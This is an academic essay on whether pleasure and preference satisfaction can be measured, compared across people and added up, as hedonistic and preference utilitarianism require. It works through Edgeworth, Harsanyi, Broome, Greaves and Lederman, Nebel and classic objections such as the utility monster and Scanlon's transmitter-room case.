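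To turn brain activity into a scale of pleasure, we would need to know how much pleasure goes with each level of activity. Imagine that certain brain cells fire 20 times a second when Cara reports mild pleasure and 40 times when she reports strong pleasure. We can tell which pleasure is greater, but the strong one is twice as great only if pleasure is proportional to the rate of firing. It might instead be proportional to the square root of the rate. We could choose between these possibilities by asking Cara to compare the two feelings, but any errors in her judgement would then carry over to the scale. We would also need to know that the same rate goes with the same pleasure in Dan, who may have more of these cells or cells that are connected differently.

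Ng describes research since the 1950s in which stimulating certain parts of the brain produced intense pleasure. This is good evidence that pleasure depends on activity in those parts. But measuring its amount in everyone is much harder than finding where it comes from, and nobody has yet found a way to do it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin expected physiological measures only to supplement people's reports. If a brain measure and a report disagreed, we would still have to decide which to believe.

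### An hour that feels longer

Edgeworth noticed that duration raises a similar problem. An hour may contain more thought and feeling for one person than for another, or for the same person at different times. In dreams, he suggested, feelings pass quickly but are weak. Suppose one state is three steps above zero and a second is two steps above, and experience flows twice as fast in the first. For the same hour, he would score the first 3 × 2 = 6 and the second 2 × 1 = 2.

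A hedonist has a reason to agree, because if only experience matters, and one mind really goes through twice as much of it in an hour, clock time seems irrelevant. But an hour can feel long without containing more experience. A dull lecture feels long because so little is happening, and it would be odd to count the boredom double just because the listener overestimates how long it took. If anything should count here, it is the speed of the experience itself, and people's estimates of elapsed time are a poor guide to that.

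Using felt duration also risks counting the speed of experience twice. Edgeworth thought that we usually combine speed and strength into a single impression of how good a moment is. If a patient who rates a pain at 6 has already allowed for how quickly the pangs follow one another, multiplying the rating by felt duration would exaggerate the pain. Clock time is therefore safer in practice, although it would give the wrong total for a being whose mind ran at a very different speed from ours.

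### Other animals

A hedonistic utilitarian has to count the pleasure and pain of every being that can feel them. One way to compare species is by welfare range, the distance between the best and worst an animal can feel at any one time. Suppose a hen's range is a tenth of a person's, and a change in farming would move 1,000 hens up by half of their range. If a person's range is 1, the gain is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50, as much as moving 50 people from the worst they could feel to the best. If a hen's range is a thousandth of a person's, the gain is only 0.5.

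So a great deal depends on a number that the hen can't tell us. Edgeworth agreed with a contemporary that capacity for pleasure generally rises "the higher a being in the scale of evolution". Biologists no longer think of evolution as a scale from lower to higher. We could rank animals by intelligence instead, but it isn't obvious that more intelligent animals feel more. Someone who understands that an injection will soon be over may suffer less from it than an animal that doesn't.

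People who attempt such estimates today have to rely on indirect signs, such as the number of neurons in an animal's brain or whether it will give up food to avoid pain, and these can support quite different numbers. A hen has far fewer neurons than a person, which suggests a small range if pleasure increases with the number of neurons. But if pain evolved to make animals treat injury as urgent, a hen may need feelings about as strong as ours. Counting noticeable steps doesn't settle the matter either. A hen that distinguished only ten levels of pain might have a narrow range or, like Cara with her toothache, a wide range that it divides coarsely.

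### When there may be no answer

Better tests could show whether people in two countries use the happiness scale in the same way. There is a fact about whether a hen feels pain when it breaks a wing, even if we never find out. But if Dan notices six steps and Cara notices four, and we know everything about their brains, choices and reports, it is not obvious that there is a further fact about whose pleasure rose more.

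Henri Bergson doubted that pleasures have sizes. In *Time and Free Will* he observes that a larger number or area contains a smaller one, but a strong feeling doesn't contain a weak one, so he asks what could make a feeling a quantity. This seems too sceptical, because temperatures don't contain each other either, yet one rise in temperature can be twice another. We can also compare differences between feelings when those differences are large enough. As Ng points out, being thrown into a pool of acid is clearly worse than an ant bite by more than an ant bite is worse than not being bitten.

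Greaves raises a more limited doubt, comparing the word "welfare" both to "big", as applied to cubes, and to "bald". There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but a man with no hair is bald however we make the word precise. If "more pleasure" works like this, a utilitarian can still say that one act produces more pleasure than another when it does so on every reasonable scale. Sparing Cara from torture by letting an ant bite Dan clearly does. Giving Dan the cushion may not, and there might then be no fact about which choice yields the greater total. Hedonistic utilitarianism would still have clear implications for many serious harms, but it would not rank every pair of outcomes, although the formula for the sum implies that it does.

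Hedonists who think that pleasure is a distinct feeling can reply that the feeling has a definite intensity in each person, whether or not anyone can measure it, and that our words for it are vague only because we know so little about it. Hedonists who follow Heathwood can't give this reply. If a feeling is pleasant because the person wants it, we can compare how pleasant it is for Cara and for Dan only by comparing how strongly each of them wants it.

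## Comparing and adding preferences across people

Every preference utilitarian has to compare how strongly different people, such as Cara and Dan, want things. Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could settle such a comparison. If Cara chooses the theatre over the cinema, we learn that she ranks it higher. If she pays £40 for a seat and Dan would pay only £10, she may want it more, or she may just have more money. We can use their choices between gambles to construct a cardinal scale for each of them, but we can't use those choices to work out how one scale relates to the other.

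Robbins told the story of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's theory because he thought himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins disliked this view but didn't think science could refute it. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) quotes his conclusion that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

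### More than a problem of measurement

Preference utilitarians can't easily claim, as some hedonists do, that there is a definite answer to who gains more even if nobody can measure it. Greaves and Lederman (2016) explain in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that the preference view bases all facts about welfare on a separate ranking for each person. Nothing in these rankings links a place in one person's to a place in another's. If the rankings are all there is to welfare, there is no fact about who gains more, and better measurement would not help.

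Yet some comparisons seem obvious. A donor who gives up $5 so that a child can have a mosquito net surely loses less than the child can expect to gain. Greaves and Lederman think that if the preference view can't account for facts like this, we should abandon it. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) argues similarly against ordinalism, the doctrine that we can learn about people's welfare only from their preferences. He thinks ordinalism is false because it rules out comparisons between people. In *Lessons from economics*, he suggests that economists deny such comparisons partly because they believe value derives only from preferences.

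Counting how many wants each person satisfies doesn't avoid the problem, because we need to know how strong the wants are. Someone who wants both a good job and a bicycle is usually better off getting only the job than only the bicycle, though she satisfies one want either way.

The problem also arises within a single life. Suppose Dan longed for adventure at twenty and longs for quiet at sixty. To judge how well his life has gone, we have to compare what he wanted at twenty with what he wants now, but his two rankings are as separate as two people's. We assumed such comparisons were possible when we computed the totals for the reluctant skydiver and for the girl kept out of school.

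### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi and Kenneth Arrow, another economist, thought that preferences could also provide a way to compare people. Suppose that in a restaurant Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his tastes. Philosophers call this an extended preference. It compares one person's situation with another's, and if Makena also has preferences between gambles over such situations, we can put all these situations on one cardinal scale.

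It isn't obvious what this preference amounts to, since Makena can't be Laurence and knows it. The legal scholar Matthew Adler takes it to be a judgement that one of them is better off than the other. Greaves and Lederman object that such a judgement can't explain what makes one of them better off. They compare the case to one described by the philosopher John Perry, who knew that someone in a supermarket was spilling sugar but didn't realise it was him. His later belief, "I am making a mess", differs from the belief that John Perry is making a mess. If we can have beliefs of this kind about who we are, we can presumably have such preferences too. We can also have them while knowing that they will never be satisfied, as a sick person can prefer to be well. Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences make sense.

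If everyone had the same extended preferences, we could say that Makena is better off than Laurence when everyone would rather be Makena. Harsanyi thought everyone would have the same ones. He argued that differences in taste have causes, such as genes and upbringing. Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, while another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi thought they disagreed only because we had left those causes out of our description of the two lives. Once we included them, he thought, everyone would rank the lives the same way, because the same psychological laws govern everyone.

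Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, finds a mistake in this argument. He illustrates it with a woman whose taste for whisky depends on how much of it she drank before. Suppose we represent her preferences about today's whisky and bread by this formula:

(whisky yesterday × whisky today) + bread today

If she has 3 glasses of whisky and 4 slices of bread today, she scores 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 if she drank 2 glasses yesterday, and 4 × 3 + 4 = 16 if she drank 4. So she seems better off for having drunk more yesterday. But we could equally well divide the whole formula by yesterday's whisky, because that never changes how she ranks today's options. The scores are then 3 + 4/2 = 5 and 3 + 4/4 = 4, and she seems worse off. Neither formula represents how she ranks different amounts of whisky yesterday, because what she drank then affects her preferences but isn't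 one of the things she is ranking.

Harsanyi's psychological laws similarly give us a single formula for everyone, but it contains a different ranking for each set of causes and doesn't compare these rankings with one another. Broome, using himself as an example, says he would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because academics have some chance of adding to knowledge. He realises that he would value knowledge less if he were a financial adviser. But he still values it now, even when he includes the causes of his values in the description of the two lives.

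Broome also discusses another argument for the same conclusion. If I took on all of Dan's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would remain, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for Dan. The same holds for anyone else who imagines being him. If each of us prefers whatever would be better for us, we must all have the same extended preferences. Broome accepts everything here except the assumption that each of us prefers what would be better for us. If welfare consists in getting what one prefers, the argument implies that Cara is better off than Dan because I would rather be Cara, and my preference can hardly make that true. We could say instead that well-informed, rational people prefer the better life because it is better, but then their preference isn't what makes it better. This objection seems more serious than the one about causes, because it would apply even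 if everyone had the same extended preferences.

### When extended preferences differ

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, accepts that extended preferences differ between people. He treats them as rankings of "histories", each of which pairs an outcome with an individual. He combines them by counting one history as at least as good as another exactly when everyone's extended preferences rank it at least as high.

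Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, object that this rule makes almost no two lives comparable. If a single person thinks education makes life worse, then an educated life is neither better than an otherwise similar uneducated one nor equally good. Even in a medium-sized country, somebody will disagree about almost any pair of lives. The rule might not even let us conclude that Queen Victoria was better off than the average Roman slave.

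Letting the majority decide instead can produce a circular ranking. Suppose a third of people rank the life of a scholar first, then a banker's, then a farmer's. Another third rank the banker's first, then the farmer's, then the scholar's, and the rest rank the farmer's first, then the scholar's, then the banker's. Two thirds would then rather be the scholar than the banker, two thirds would rather be the banker than the farmer, and two thirds would rather be the farmer than the scholar.

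Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty isn't special to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings meets all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It always gives a complete and transitive ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
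- No one is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

The fourth condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow was thinking of social choices such as elections, but his proof applies equally to extended preferences.

Greaves and Lederman think some of these conditions are too strong for comparing lives. For instance, a rule needn't cover irrational rankings, and some pairs of lives may be incomparable. But they prove that even with much weaker conditions, every individual has a veto over a wide range of comparisons, so we face much the same problem as with Adler's rule. Using people's preferences between gambles doesn't help as long as we keep independence of irrelevant alternatives. They recommend giving up that condition, so that how Cara's life compares with Dan's can depend on how people rank other lives.

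Even if we found a good rule for combining extended preferences, it might conflict with people's preferences about their own lives. Suppose Cara and Dan would each rather eat fish than meat. But everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Cara eating meat than Dan eating fish, and would rather be Dan eating meat than Cara eating fish. If we follow each person's own preference where only their own life is concerned, and everyone's shared preference otherwise, we get a circle:

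Cara with fish > Cara with meat > Dan with fish > Dan with meat > Cara with fish

This can happen only if Cara thinks that, if she were Dan, she would be better off eating what Dan likes less, and Dan thinks the same about being Cara. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance rules this out, because it requires everyone to defer to Dan's tastes when they imagine being Dan. But people may not defer in this way. Greaves and Lederman imagine Olga, who values scholarship so highly that she would rather be an academic than a banker even if she had a banker's tastes, and she needn't be misinformed or illogical to prefer this.

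They argue that defenders of extended preferences then face a trilemma. If we let preferences like Olga's count, we may have to say that something is better for a banker even though the banker prefers something else, which contradicts the preference view. We could instead require rational people never to prefer a worse life, and allow them to disagree only where neither life is better. But people disagree about nearly every pair of lives, so there would be hardly any facts about who is better off.

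The remaining option is to require rational preferences to match the facts about welfare exactly. Everyone's extended preferences would then agree, but the theory would be circular, because it defines those facts by what rational people prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining that 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then counting people as rational only if they have true beliefs about mathematics. Oddly, what Robert would prefer if he were rational could also depend on whether Sarah existed, even if he didn't care about her, because his preferences would have to match the ones she would have if she were rational.

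The obvious solution is to bring in something besides preferences. Broome (2008), in *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, thinks every version of the theory must do this. If what is good depends on people's preferences, something must determine how it depends on them. If that too is a matter of preference, we can ask the same question again. Broome sees no great harm in borrowing other considerations, but he thinks some would conflict with the view itself, because they would make what is good depend on something other than preferences. He concludes that preferences can be only part of what determines the good.

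### Giving everyone the same scale

One could add a rule that puts everyone's preferences on the same scale. The best-known rule sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1, and uses their preferences between gambles to place the other options in between. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the sum of these numbers. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara are choosing between three plans for a shared garden.

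| Plan | Ada | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Y wins. But if Z is no longer possible, Y becomes the worst plan for Ada and Ben, and its score from each of them drops from 0.9 to 0. X then beats Y by 2 to 1, though no one has changed their mind about either plan.

The rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Greaves and Lederman recommended for extended preferences. This has some merit, because Ada and Ben care much less about the difference between X and Y than about the difference between either plan and Z, and we couldn't tell this from the choice between X and Y alone. When there are only two options and no one is indifferent between them, relative utilitarianism is just majority voting, which ignores how much people care.

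If we apply the rule to the donor's choice and count only what each person wants for themselves, the donor's best option is keeping the $5 and the child's is getting the net, so each scores 1. The result is a tie, although the child has more to gain. To get the right answer, we have to base the scales on a much wider range of outcomes, perhaps everything that could happen to each of them, so that losing $5 is a very small step on the donor's scale.

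But the result depends on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose we add plan W to the garden example. Ada and Ben dislike it as much as Z, and Cara finds it so awful that X moves up to 0.9 on her scale. X now beats Y by 2.9 to 2.8. Nobody wants W, but adding it reverses the result by shrinking Cara's preference for Y over X on her scale. If we include every outcome that anyone can imagine, people who can imagine a uniquely terrible fate will have less say about everything else. And if things could always get better or worse, the scale has no ends.

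### The axioms for relative utilitarianism

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived relative utilitarianism in 1999 from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their rule takes everyone's preferences between gambles and produces a single ranking of the same gambles. They require it to treat people alike, to respond to people's preferences without counting anyone's against them, and not to change abruptly when preferences change slightly. In place of independence of irrelevant alternatives, they require only that ignoring redundant options leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. An option is redundant if everyone is indifferent between it and the same gamble over the other options.

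In the garden example, a fourth plan that all three people found as good as a coin toss between X and Y would be redundant. Adding it wouldn't change anyone's best or worst plan, so the scales would stay the same. Z isn't redundant, because Ada finds it worse than any gamble between X and Y. The axiom is therefore much easier to accept than Arrow's condition. But it still requires us to ignore everything about people except their preferences over the listed options. A critic will say that this is why the donor and the child tied.

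Karni and Weymark start from Harsanyi's conditions, which lead to a weighted sum, and add an axiom that makes the weights equal. They measure how strongly someone prefers one gamble to another by the difference between them on that person's 0–1 scale. If Cara prefers p to q by 0.1, then switching from q to p is worth as much to her as an extra ten percentage points of chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst. Their impartiality axiom is that if Cara prefers p to q, Dan prefers q to p equally strongly, and nobody else minds, then p and q are equally good. Since Harsanyi's theorem makes the moral difference between p and q

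(Cara's weight × 0.1) − (Dan's weight × 0.1),

and the axiom makes this zero, the two weights must be equal. The proof also assumes that for each person there are two gambles that only that person has a preference between.

Mongin and d'Aspremont thought that equal weights required comparing different possible sets of preferences, for example by swapping Cara's preferences with Dan's. Karni and Weymark derive equal weights from a single set, but only because they have already decided that 0.1 for Cara counts the same as 0.1 for Dan. They acknowledge that this is a normative judgement, and follow Robbins in treating people as if they had equal capacities for welfare, even if their capacities differ. They also grant that if each person's welfare had its own objective scale, their rule would probably not add up welfare as measured on those scales. Sen's warning in *Equality of What?* about building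 moral judgements into the scales applies here.

In 2021 Florian Brandl derived a version of the rule for people who disagree about probabilities, which averages their beliefs and adds up their 0–1 utilities. The two rivals were each 90 per cent sure of winning their duel, so each man's average chance of winning is 50 per cent. On a scale where losing is 0 and winning is 1, not fighting is worth about 0.83 to each of them and fighting only 0.5, so the rule ranks not fighting higher, although both men want the duel. In 2013 Yves Sprumont used 0–1 scales in a rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off, so putting people on the same scale doesn't commit us to adding up their utilities.

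### Other ways to set the scale

Greaves and Lederman call an approach "structuralist" if it compares people using only the structure of each person's own ranking. The simplest such approach counts positions, so Ada's worst plan gets 1, the next gets 2, and her best gets 3. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed another, mainly for weighing moral theories when we don't know which is right. It scales everyone's numbers to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the person's own mean. In the table, this method gives each person a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

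| Method | X and Y only | X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Position in ranking | X wins, 5 to 4 | Tie, 7 to 7 |
| Worst 0, best 1 | X wins, 2 to 1 | Y wins, 2.8 to 2 |
| Equal variance | X wins, 1 to −1 | Y wins, 2.41 to 0.41 |

All three methods treat people alike, and all three give a different result when we add Z. Counting positions ignores how small the gap between X and Y is for Ada and Ben. Equal variance takes account of every option, so a single extreme one has less influence than on the 0–1 scale. But the result also depends on how we count the options. Suppose Ada rates X, Y and Z at 1, 0 and 0.5, while Ben rates them at 0, 1 and 0. On the 0–1 scale, Ada's preference for X over Y balances Ben's preference for Y over X. With equal variance, hers counts about 1.15 times as much as his. If we then divide Z into eight almost identical plans, hers counts about 1.34 times as much, though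 neither person's preferences have changed.

A preference utilitarian could argue that equal variance gives people a more equal say, on average, across all the options. But people with an equal say may not have equally strong wants. If Ben's wishes are mild and Ada's are desperate, none of the three methods reflects the difference. The methods may be fair for committee decisions, but we can't use them to work out whose life would improve more.

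### Nebel on doing without comparisons

Following Sen, economists usually explain Arrow's theorem as the result of too little information. If we knew how one person's welfare compared with another's, we could meet all of Arrow's conditions. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, argues that we don't need such comparisons to escape the theorem. When we can't compare people, economists usually require a rule to give the same verdict after any change to one person's numbers that keeps their order, because they think only the order means anything. Nebel replaces the numbers with the degrees of welfare they stand for. Writing a brick's mass as 2,000 grams instead of 2 kilograms doesn't change the mass, but a heavier brick has a different mass. In the same way, a rule may respond to real changes in someone's welfare even if it has to ignore changes in the numbers we use to represent it.

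Nebel describes a rule that needs only each person's own ordering. We pick a level of welfare for each person and prefer the outcome that puts more people above their own level. If two outcomes tie, we choose whichever is better for Cara, and if they are equally good for her, whichever is better for Dan. Cara isn't a dictator, because the headcount comes first. We also never compare her welfare with Dan's, just as we can say that one object is hotter than boiling water and another is heavier than a kilogram without comparing heat with weight.

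Nebel allows that there may be other reasons to reject special levels. One is that we need some way to choose them. If Cara's level were close to the best life she could have and Dan's were close to the worst he could have, Dan would almost always count as above his level and Cara almost never would. This looks unfair to one of them, but we can't explain why without comparing the two levels. The rule also isn't a sum, so it doesn't help a utilitarian.

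In *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Nebel (2022) defends something closer to utilitarianism, arguing that Harsanyi was right to think his theorem doesn't depend on comparisons between people, as long as we treat the weights as constants with units, not as plain numbers. Bentham likened adding different people's utilities to adding apples to pears. Shopkeepers can add apples to pears on a bill because prices convert both into amounts of money. Three kilograms of apples at £2 a kilogram and two of pears at £4 come to £14. If we weigh the apples in grams, the price per gram is a thousandth of the price per kilogram, so the bill is the same.

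When we multiplied Ben's numbers by four, his −2 became −8 and the recommendation about telling Ada changed. On Nebel's proposal, his weight would fall to a quarter at the same time, so the total would still be 6 − 8 × ¼ = 4. A weighted sum can therefore make sense without comparisons between people, but this doesn't determine which weights Ada's friend should use. If she had started by giving Ben four times the weight, the total would have been −2, which is just as consistent. A utilitarian wants to say that one choice of weights treats Ada and Ben equally, but can't say which one without some comparison between them.

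Nebel's work also clarifies what a preference utilitarian would have to establish. In *The Sum of Well-Being* (2023), he argues that talk of a total presupposes much more than numbers we can compare between people. *Ethics without numbers* describes a structure that would be enough to compare gains and losses. We can think of the interval between two levels of welfare as the strength of a rational person's preference for a life at one level over a life at the other. If we can say when an interval for Cara is as large as an interval for Dan, we can lay such intervals end to end and add up gains and losses. But Cara's and Dan's rankings don't determine when two such intervals are equal.

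*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* makes a similar point about concepts that combine several dimensions, such as biodiversity. It offers a way to avoid an impossibility theorem about dimensions measured on different kinds of scale, but many ways of combining these dimensions remain possible.

### Taking strength of desire as basic

Greaves and Lederman suggest that preference theorists could instead accept basic facts about how strongly people want things. We say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does, and we seem to mean something by it. If the strength of a want is as real as the intensity of a feeling, the preference utilitarian is no worse off than the hedonist. They note that hardly anyone has explored this idea.

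Anyone who compares preferences by strength of desire would have to explain what that strength is. It can't simply be how hard someone will work to get something, since energetic people work hard for things they only mildly want. Heathwood might say it is how strongly something attracts a person. If attraction is something we feel, we can't measure it without solving the problems hedonists have in measuring pleasure, such as whether the smallest difference one person can notice is as large as the smallest difference another can notice. If we don't feel it, it is unclear what evidence would show that one person's attraction was twice as strong as another's.

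We may often not need exact comparisons. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, looks for a compromise between theories that assume precise comparisons and theories that allow none. Suppose Ada's friend can tell only that Ada's wish for the truth is between two and five times as strong as Ben's wish for silence. On every estimate, telling her satisfies more preference than it frustrates, so a preference utilitarian can recommend it. If Ada's wish might be anywhere from half as strong to five times as strong, silence would satisfy more preference on some estimates, and a preference utilitarian cannot definitely recommend either.

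## Whether adding welfare is fair, and whether new lives add to it

Many critics of utilitarianism would object to adding up people's gains and losses, in pleasure or in preference satisfaction, even if we could measure them exactly and compare them easily. Their objections mostly apply to both kinds of utilitarianism, but some of the replies work better for one kind than the other.

### Treating many people as one

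A sensible person puts up with the dentist's drill today to avoid worse pain next year. Utilitarians accept the same exchange when one person bears the pain and another gets the benefit. Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarians apply to a whole society the way one person chooses for himself, and that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick added that someone who suffers for other people's benefit has only one life and gets no "overbalancing good" in return.

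Rawls's account of utilitarians as reaching their view by treating society as a single person fits some of them. Hare turned a conflict between three people into a conflict among the teacher's own wants, and Harsanyi imagined one observer who might become anybody. But neither Harsanyi's aggregation theorem nor Ng's argument from weak majorities treats society this way.

Nozick objects to sacrifices that go uncompensated. The doctor who stays in town during the epidemic loses 30 without compensation, but if she leaves, her patients miss out on 50 without compensation too. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts some uncompensated sacrifices. This doesn't answer Nozick, who opposed such taxes, but it does bear on Rawls, whose own theory requires the rich to give up a good deal. *The Separateness of Persons and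 Liberal Theory* traces the difference between the two men's theories to what each thought morally important about being a person. If so, the fact that we are separate doesn't tell us what should replace adding welfare. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, argues that the objection gives no reason to reject adding under any of the several interpretations he considers.

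Another worry is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell imagines Connie, who has two poison victims and enough antidote for one. Total welfare will be the same whichever one she saves, so she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that something is wrong with Connie, but blames her idea of what is valuable. She cares only about the total, when she should care separately about each victim. If she did, she would feel torn and would regret losing whichever one she couldn't save, but she would still always choose the greater total.

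Chappell also thinks utilitarians should relieve Bob's pain because it is bad for Bob, not because they want a world with less pain. Hedonists can agree, but this is awkward for those who rely on introspection. If a pleasure is good only because of what it is like, it is unclear why Bob matters. The ordinary preference view avoids this problem because it values Bob getting what he wants. Rabinowicz's object interpretation loses this advantage because it values the forest's survival whether or not that benefits anyone.

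Rawls assumed that we may add up gains and losses within one life. This is easier to accept for pleasure than for preferences. Most of us don't mind whether a pleasant hour comes on Monday or Thursday. But making the reluctant skydiver jump to satisfy a preference he no longer has looks rather like sacrificing one person for another. For a preference utilitarian, then, adding within one life differs less sharply from adding across lives, because both can seem unfair.

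### Monsters and expensive tastes

Nozick's utility monster gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose each apple gives the monster 100 units of pleasure, however many it has already eaten, while a hungry person loses 50 by going without one. Maximising the total would then mean giving every apple to the monster, even as everyone else starves.

Hedonists can reply that we have no idea what such pleasure would be like. We probably picture an ordinary glutton, and nobody thinks a glutton should eat while others starve. This is a reason to distrust our reaction, but hedonists still have to accept that if the monster existed, it should get the apples.

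A monster of preference is easier to imagine, because it needn't feel anything unusual. Suppose Felix wants a statue of himself on the hill above his town with strength 10,000, and each of his 5,000 neighbours wants the hill left alone with strength 1. The statue would give Felix 5 units of pleasure, about as much as a new garden would, and its absence wouldn't distress him. Each neighbour would lose a tenth of a unit of pleasure from having to look at it. A hedonistic utilitarian will oppose the statue, because the neighbours would lose 500 units of pleasure and Felix would gain only 5. A preference utilitarian will support it, because Felix's preference is twice as strong as his neighbours' preferences combined.

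Heathwood could answer that Felix isn't really attracted to the statue that strongly. Putting everyone on a 0–1 scale would also stop Felix from outvoting the town, but it would equally limit someone who really did have far more at stake.

Expensive tastes are wants that take more resources than usual to satisfy. People who have them are in some ways the opposite of the monster, because they get little from each pound spent on them. Suppose a charity has £60 for suppers. Most of its guests would get 6 units of pleasure from a £10 stew, but Grace enjoys only oysters, which cost £60 and would also give her 6 units. Six stews produce 36 units and the oysters produce 6, so a charity that maximises total pleasure would buy the stews and leave Grace hungry. Her taste is a bigger problem for someone who wants to make everyone equally well off, because they would have to spend six times as much on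 her as on each of the other guests.

If Grace wants oysters with strength 50 and each of the six others wants stew with strength 6, the preference utilitarian will buy the oysters, because 50 is more than the others' total of 36. Yet Grace would enjoy the oysters no more than each of the others would enjoy the stew, and she may have cultivated the taste deliberately. Both kinds of utilitarian can refuse to encourage such tastes because of the long-term harm, but in a single case only the hedonist has a direct reason to refuse her.

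One could also try to change what Grace likes. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, quotes Rawls's charge that anyone who values satisfaction in this way must be ready to take up new aims and give up old loyalties whenever doing so promises more satisfaction. A hedonist can accept this about oysters without much regret, since a taste for them was only a means to pleasure. Brian Barry replied that preference theorists can value satisfying the wants people actually have without valuing the creation of new ones that are easier to satisfy.

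### The man in the transmitter room

In T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. We can save him from an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that many people are enjoying. Suppose the hour of pain would lower Jones's welfare by 10,000 units and the interruption would lower each viewer's by 2. If there are more than 5,000 viewers, total welfare is higher if we leave him where he is. Most people think we should help him however many are watching.

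Utilitarians often reply that we can't grasp large numbers. A million viewers and a billion viewers feel much the same to us, although the second audience loses a thousand times as much. Parfit also argued against a principle that might seem to protect people like Jones. On this principle, we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of others another minute. Suppose a community of just over a million people faces this choice once for each member. Everyone gains a year if the community always chooses the year, but more than a million minutes, or about two years, if it always chooses the minutes.

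This shows that the community would be foolish to follow the principle every time, but it is less clear what it shows about a single choice. Over the whole series, each person who gives up a year gets back two years' worth of minutes, whereas Jones gets nothing back from the football. A utilitarian can answer that each choice is worth the same whether or not anyone repeats it, but this assumes that how the benefits are spread among people makes no difference.

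In this example, the hedonist counts the viewers' annoyance, while the preference utilitarian can ask what the viewers would want if they knew about Jones. Suppose that, of 10,000 viewers, 6,000 would then prefer to stop the match and 4,000 would prefer to continue it, each with strength 2. If Jones wants to be out of pain with strength 10,000, the total for helping him is 10,000 + 12,000 = 22,000, against 8,000 for continuing the match. This is an advantage for preference utilitarianism, but it depends on the audience being kind. It also disappears if the preference utilitarian follows Dworkin and excludes preferences about other people, which leaves 20,000 for the football and 10,000 for Jones.

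### Priority to the worse off

Parfit suggested that we want to help Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers. On the priority view, the worse off someone is, the more a benefit to them matters. We still add up welfare, but first we take something like the square root of each person's. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a version of utilitarianism with this kind of priority is compatible with the separateness of persons.

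The priority view is more plausible than refusing to add welfare. If we attended only to the largest single claim, we would give one adult fifty more years of life rather than give five more years to each of a million children with cancer. If we attended only to the worst-off person, we would give a lollipop to the most miserable person on earth rather than prevent a pandemic that would never reach them. The priority view avoids both results, but it doesn't protect Jones completely. If each unit of his pain counts ten times as much as a unit of the football viewers' enjoyment, 50,000 viewers will balance his pain instead of 5,000.

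The priority view also needs more information than the sum does, because it depends on where each person's zero lies. Suppose a treatment could raise Cara from 1 to 4 or Dan from 64 to 81. The sum favours Dan by 17 to 3, while the square-root rule gives a tie, since each person's square root rises by 1. Now suppose we had set Dan's zero sixty points too low, so that he would really go from 4 to 21. He still gains 17, so the sum favours him by the same amount, but the square-root rule now favours him by about 2.6 to 1. Hedonists can use a neutral feeling as zero. A ranking of options has no such point, so the priority view is harder to combine with preferences.

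Preference utilitarians do have a good objection to giving priority to the worse off, though. Suppose a choice affects only Cara, and we measure her welfare by her own preferences among gambles. She can have 36 for certain or toss a coin for 100 or nothing. She prefers the toss, but the square-root rule favours the certain 36, so it implies that we should stop her from tossing. It is odd to overrule Cara in order to give priority to the worse off when she is the only person affected. A hedonist can make the same objection only by assuming that expected pleasure is the right guide to what is good for Cara.

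### Replacing one being with another

In all these cases the same people exist whatever we do. When our choice affects who exists, utilitarians also have to decide whether a new happy life adds to the total. Singer names two possible answers, which Persson (1995) discusses in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable*. On the total view, we can increase pleasure either by pleasing existing beings or by creating new ones. On the prior existence view, we count only those who exist, or will exist, regardless of what we choose.

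Hedonists usually take the total view, which has the alarming consequence that killing someone can be an improvement if we replace her with someone happier. Suppose she has 30 units of pleasure ahead of her. If we killed her painlessly, without upsetting anyone, and created someone else who would have 35, the total would rise by 5. Singer compared beings on this view to receptacles. It doesn't matter if one breaks, as long as we can pour its contents into another without spilling.

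Singer accepted a version of this in 1979 for animals with no conception of themselves as having a future, and later for human beings at a similar mental level, including newborn infants. But he didn't think that persons, meaning beings who are aware of themselves and can want to go on living, were replaceable. McMahan (2025) explains in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* that Singer thought this was one of the main advantages of preference utilitarianism. If we kill someone who wants to live, we frustrate that want, and creating somebody else doesn't make up for it.

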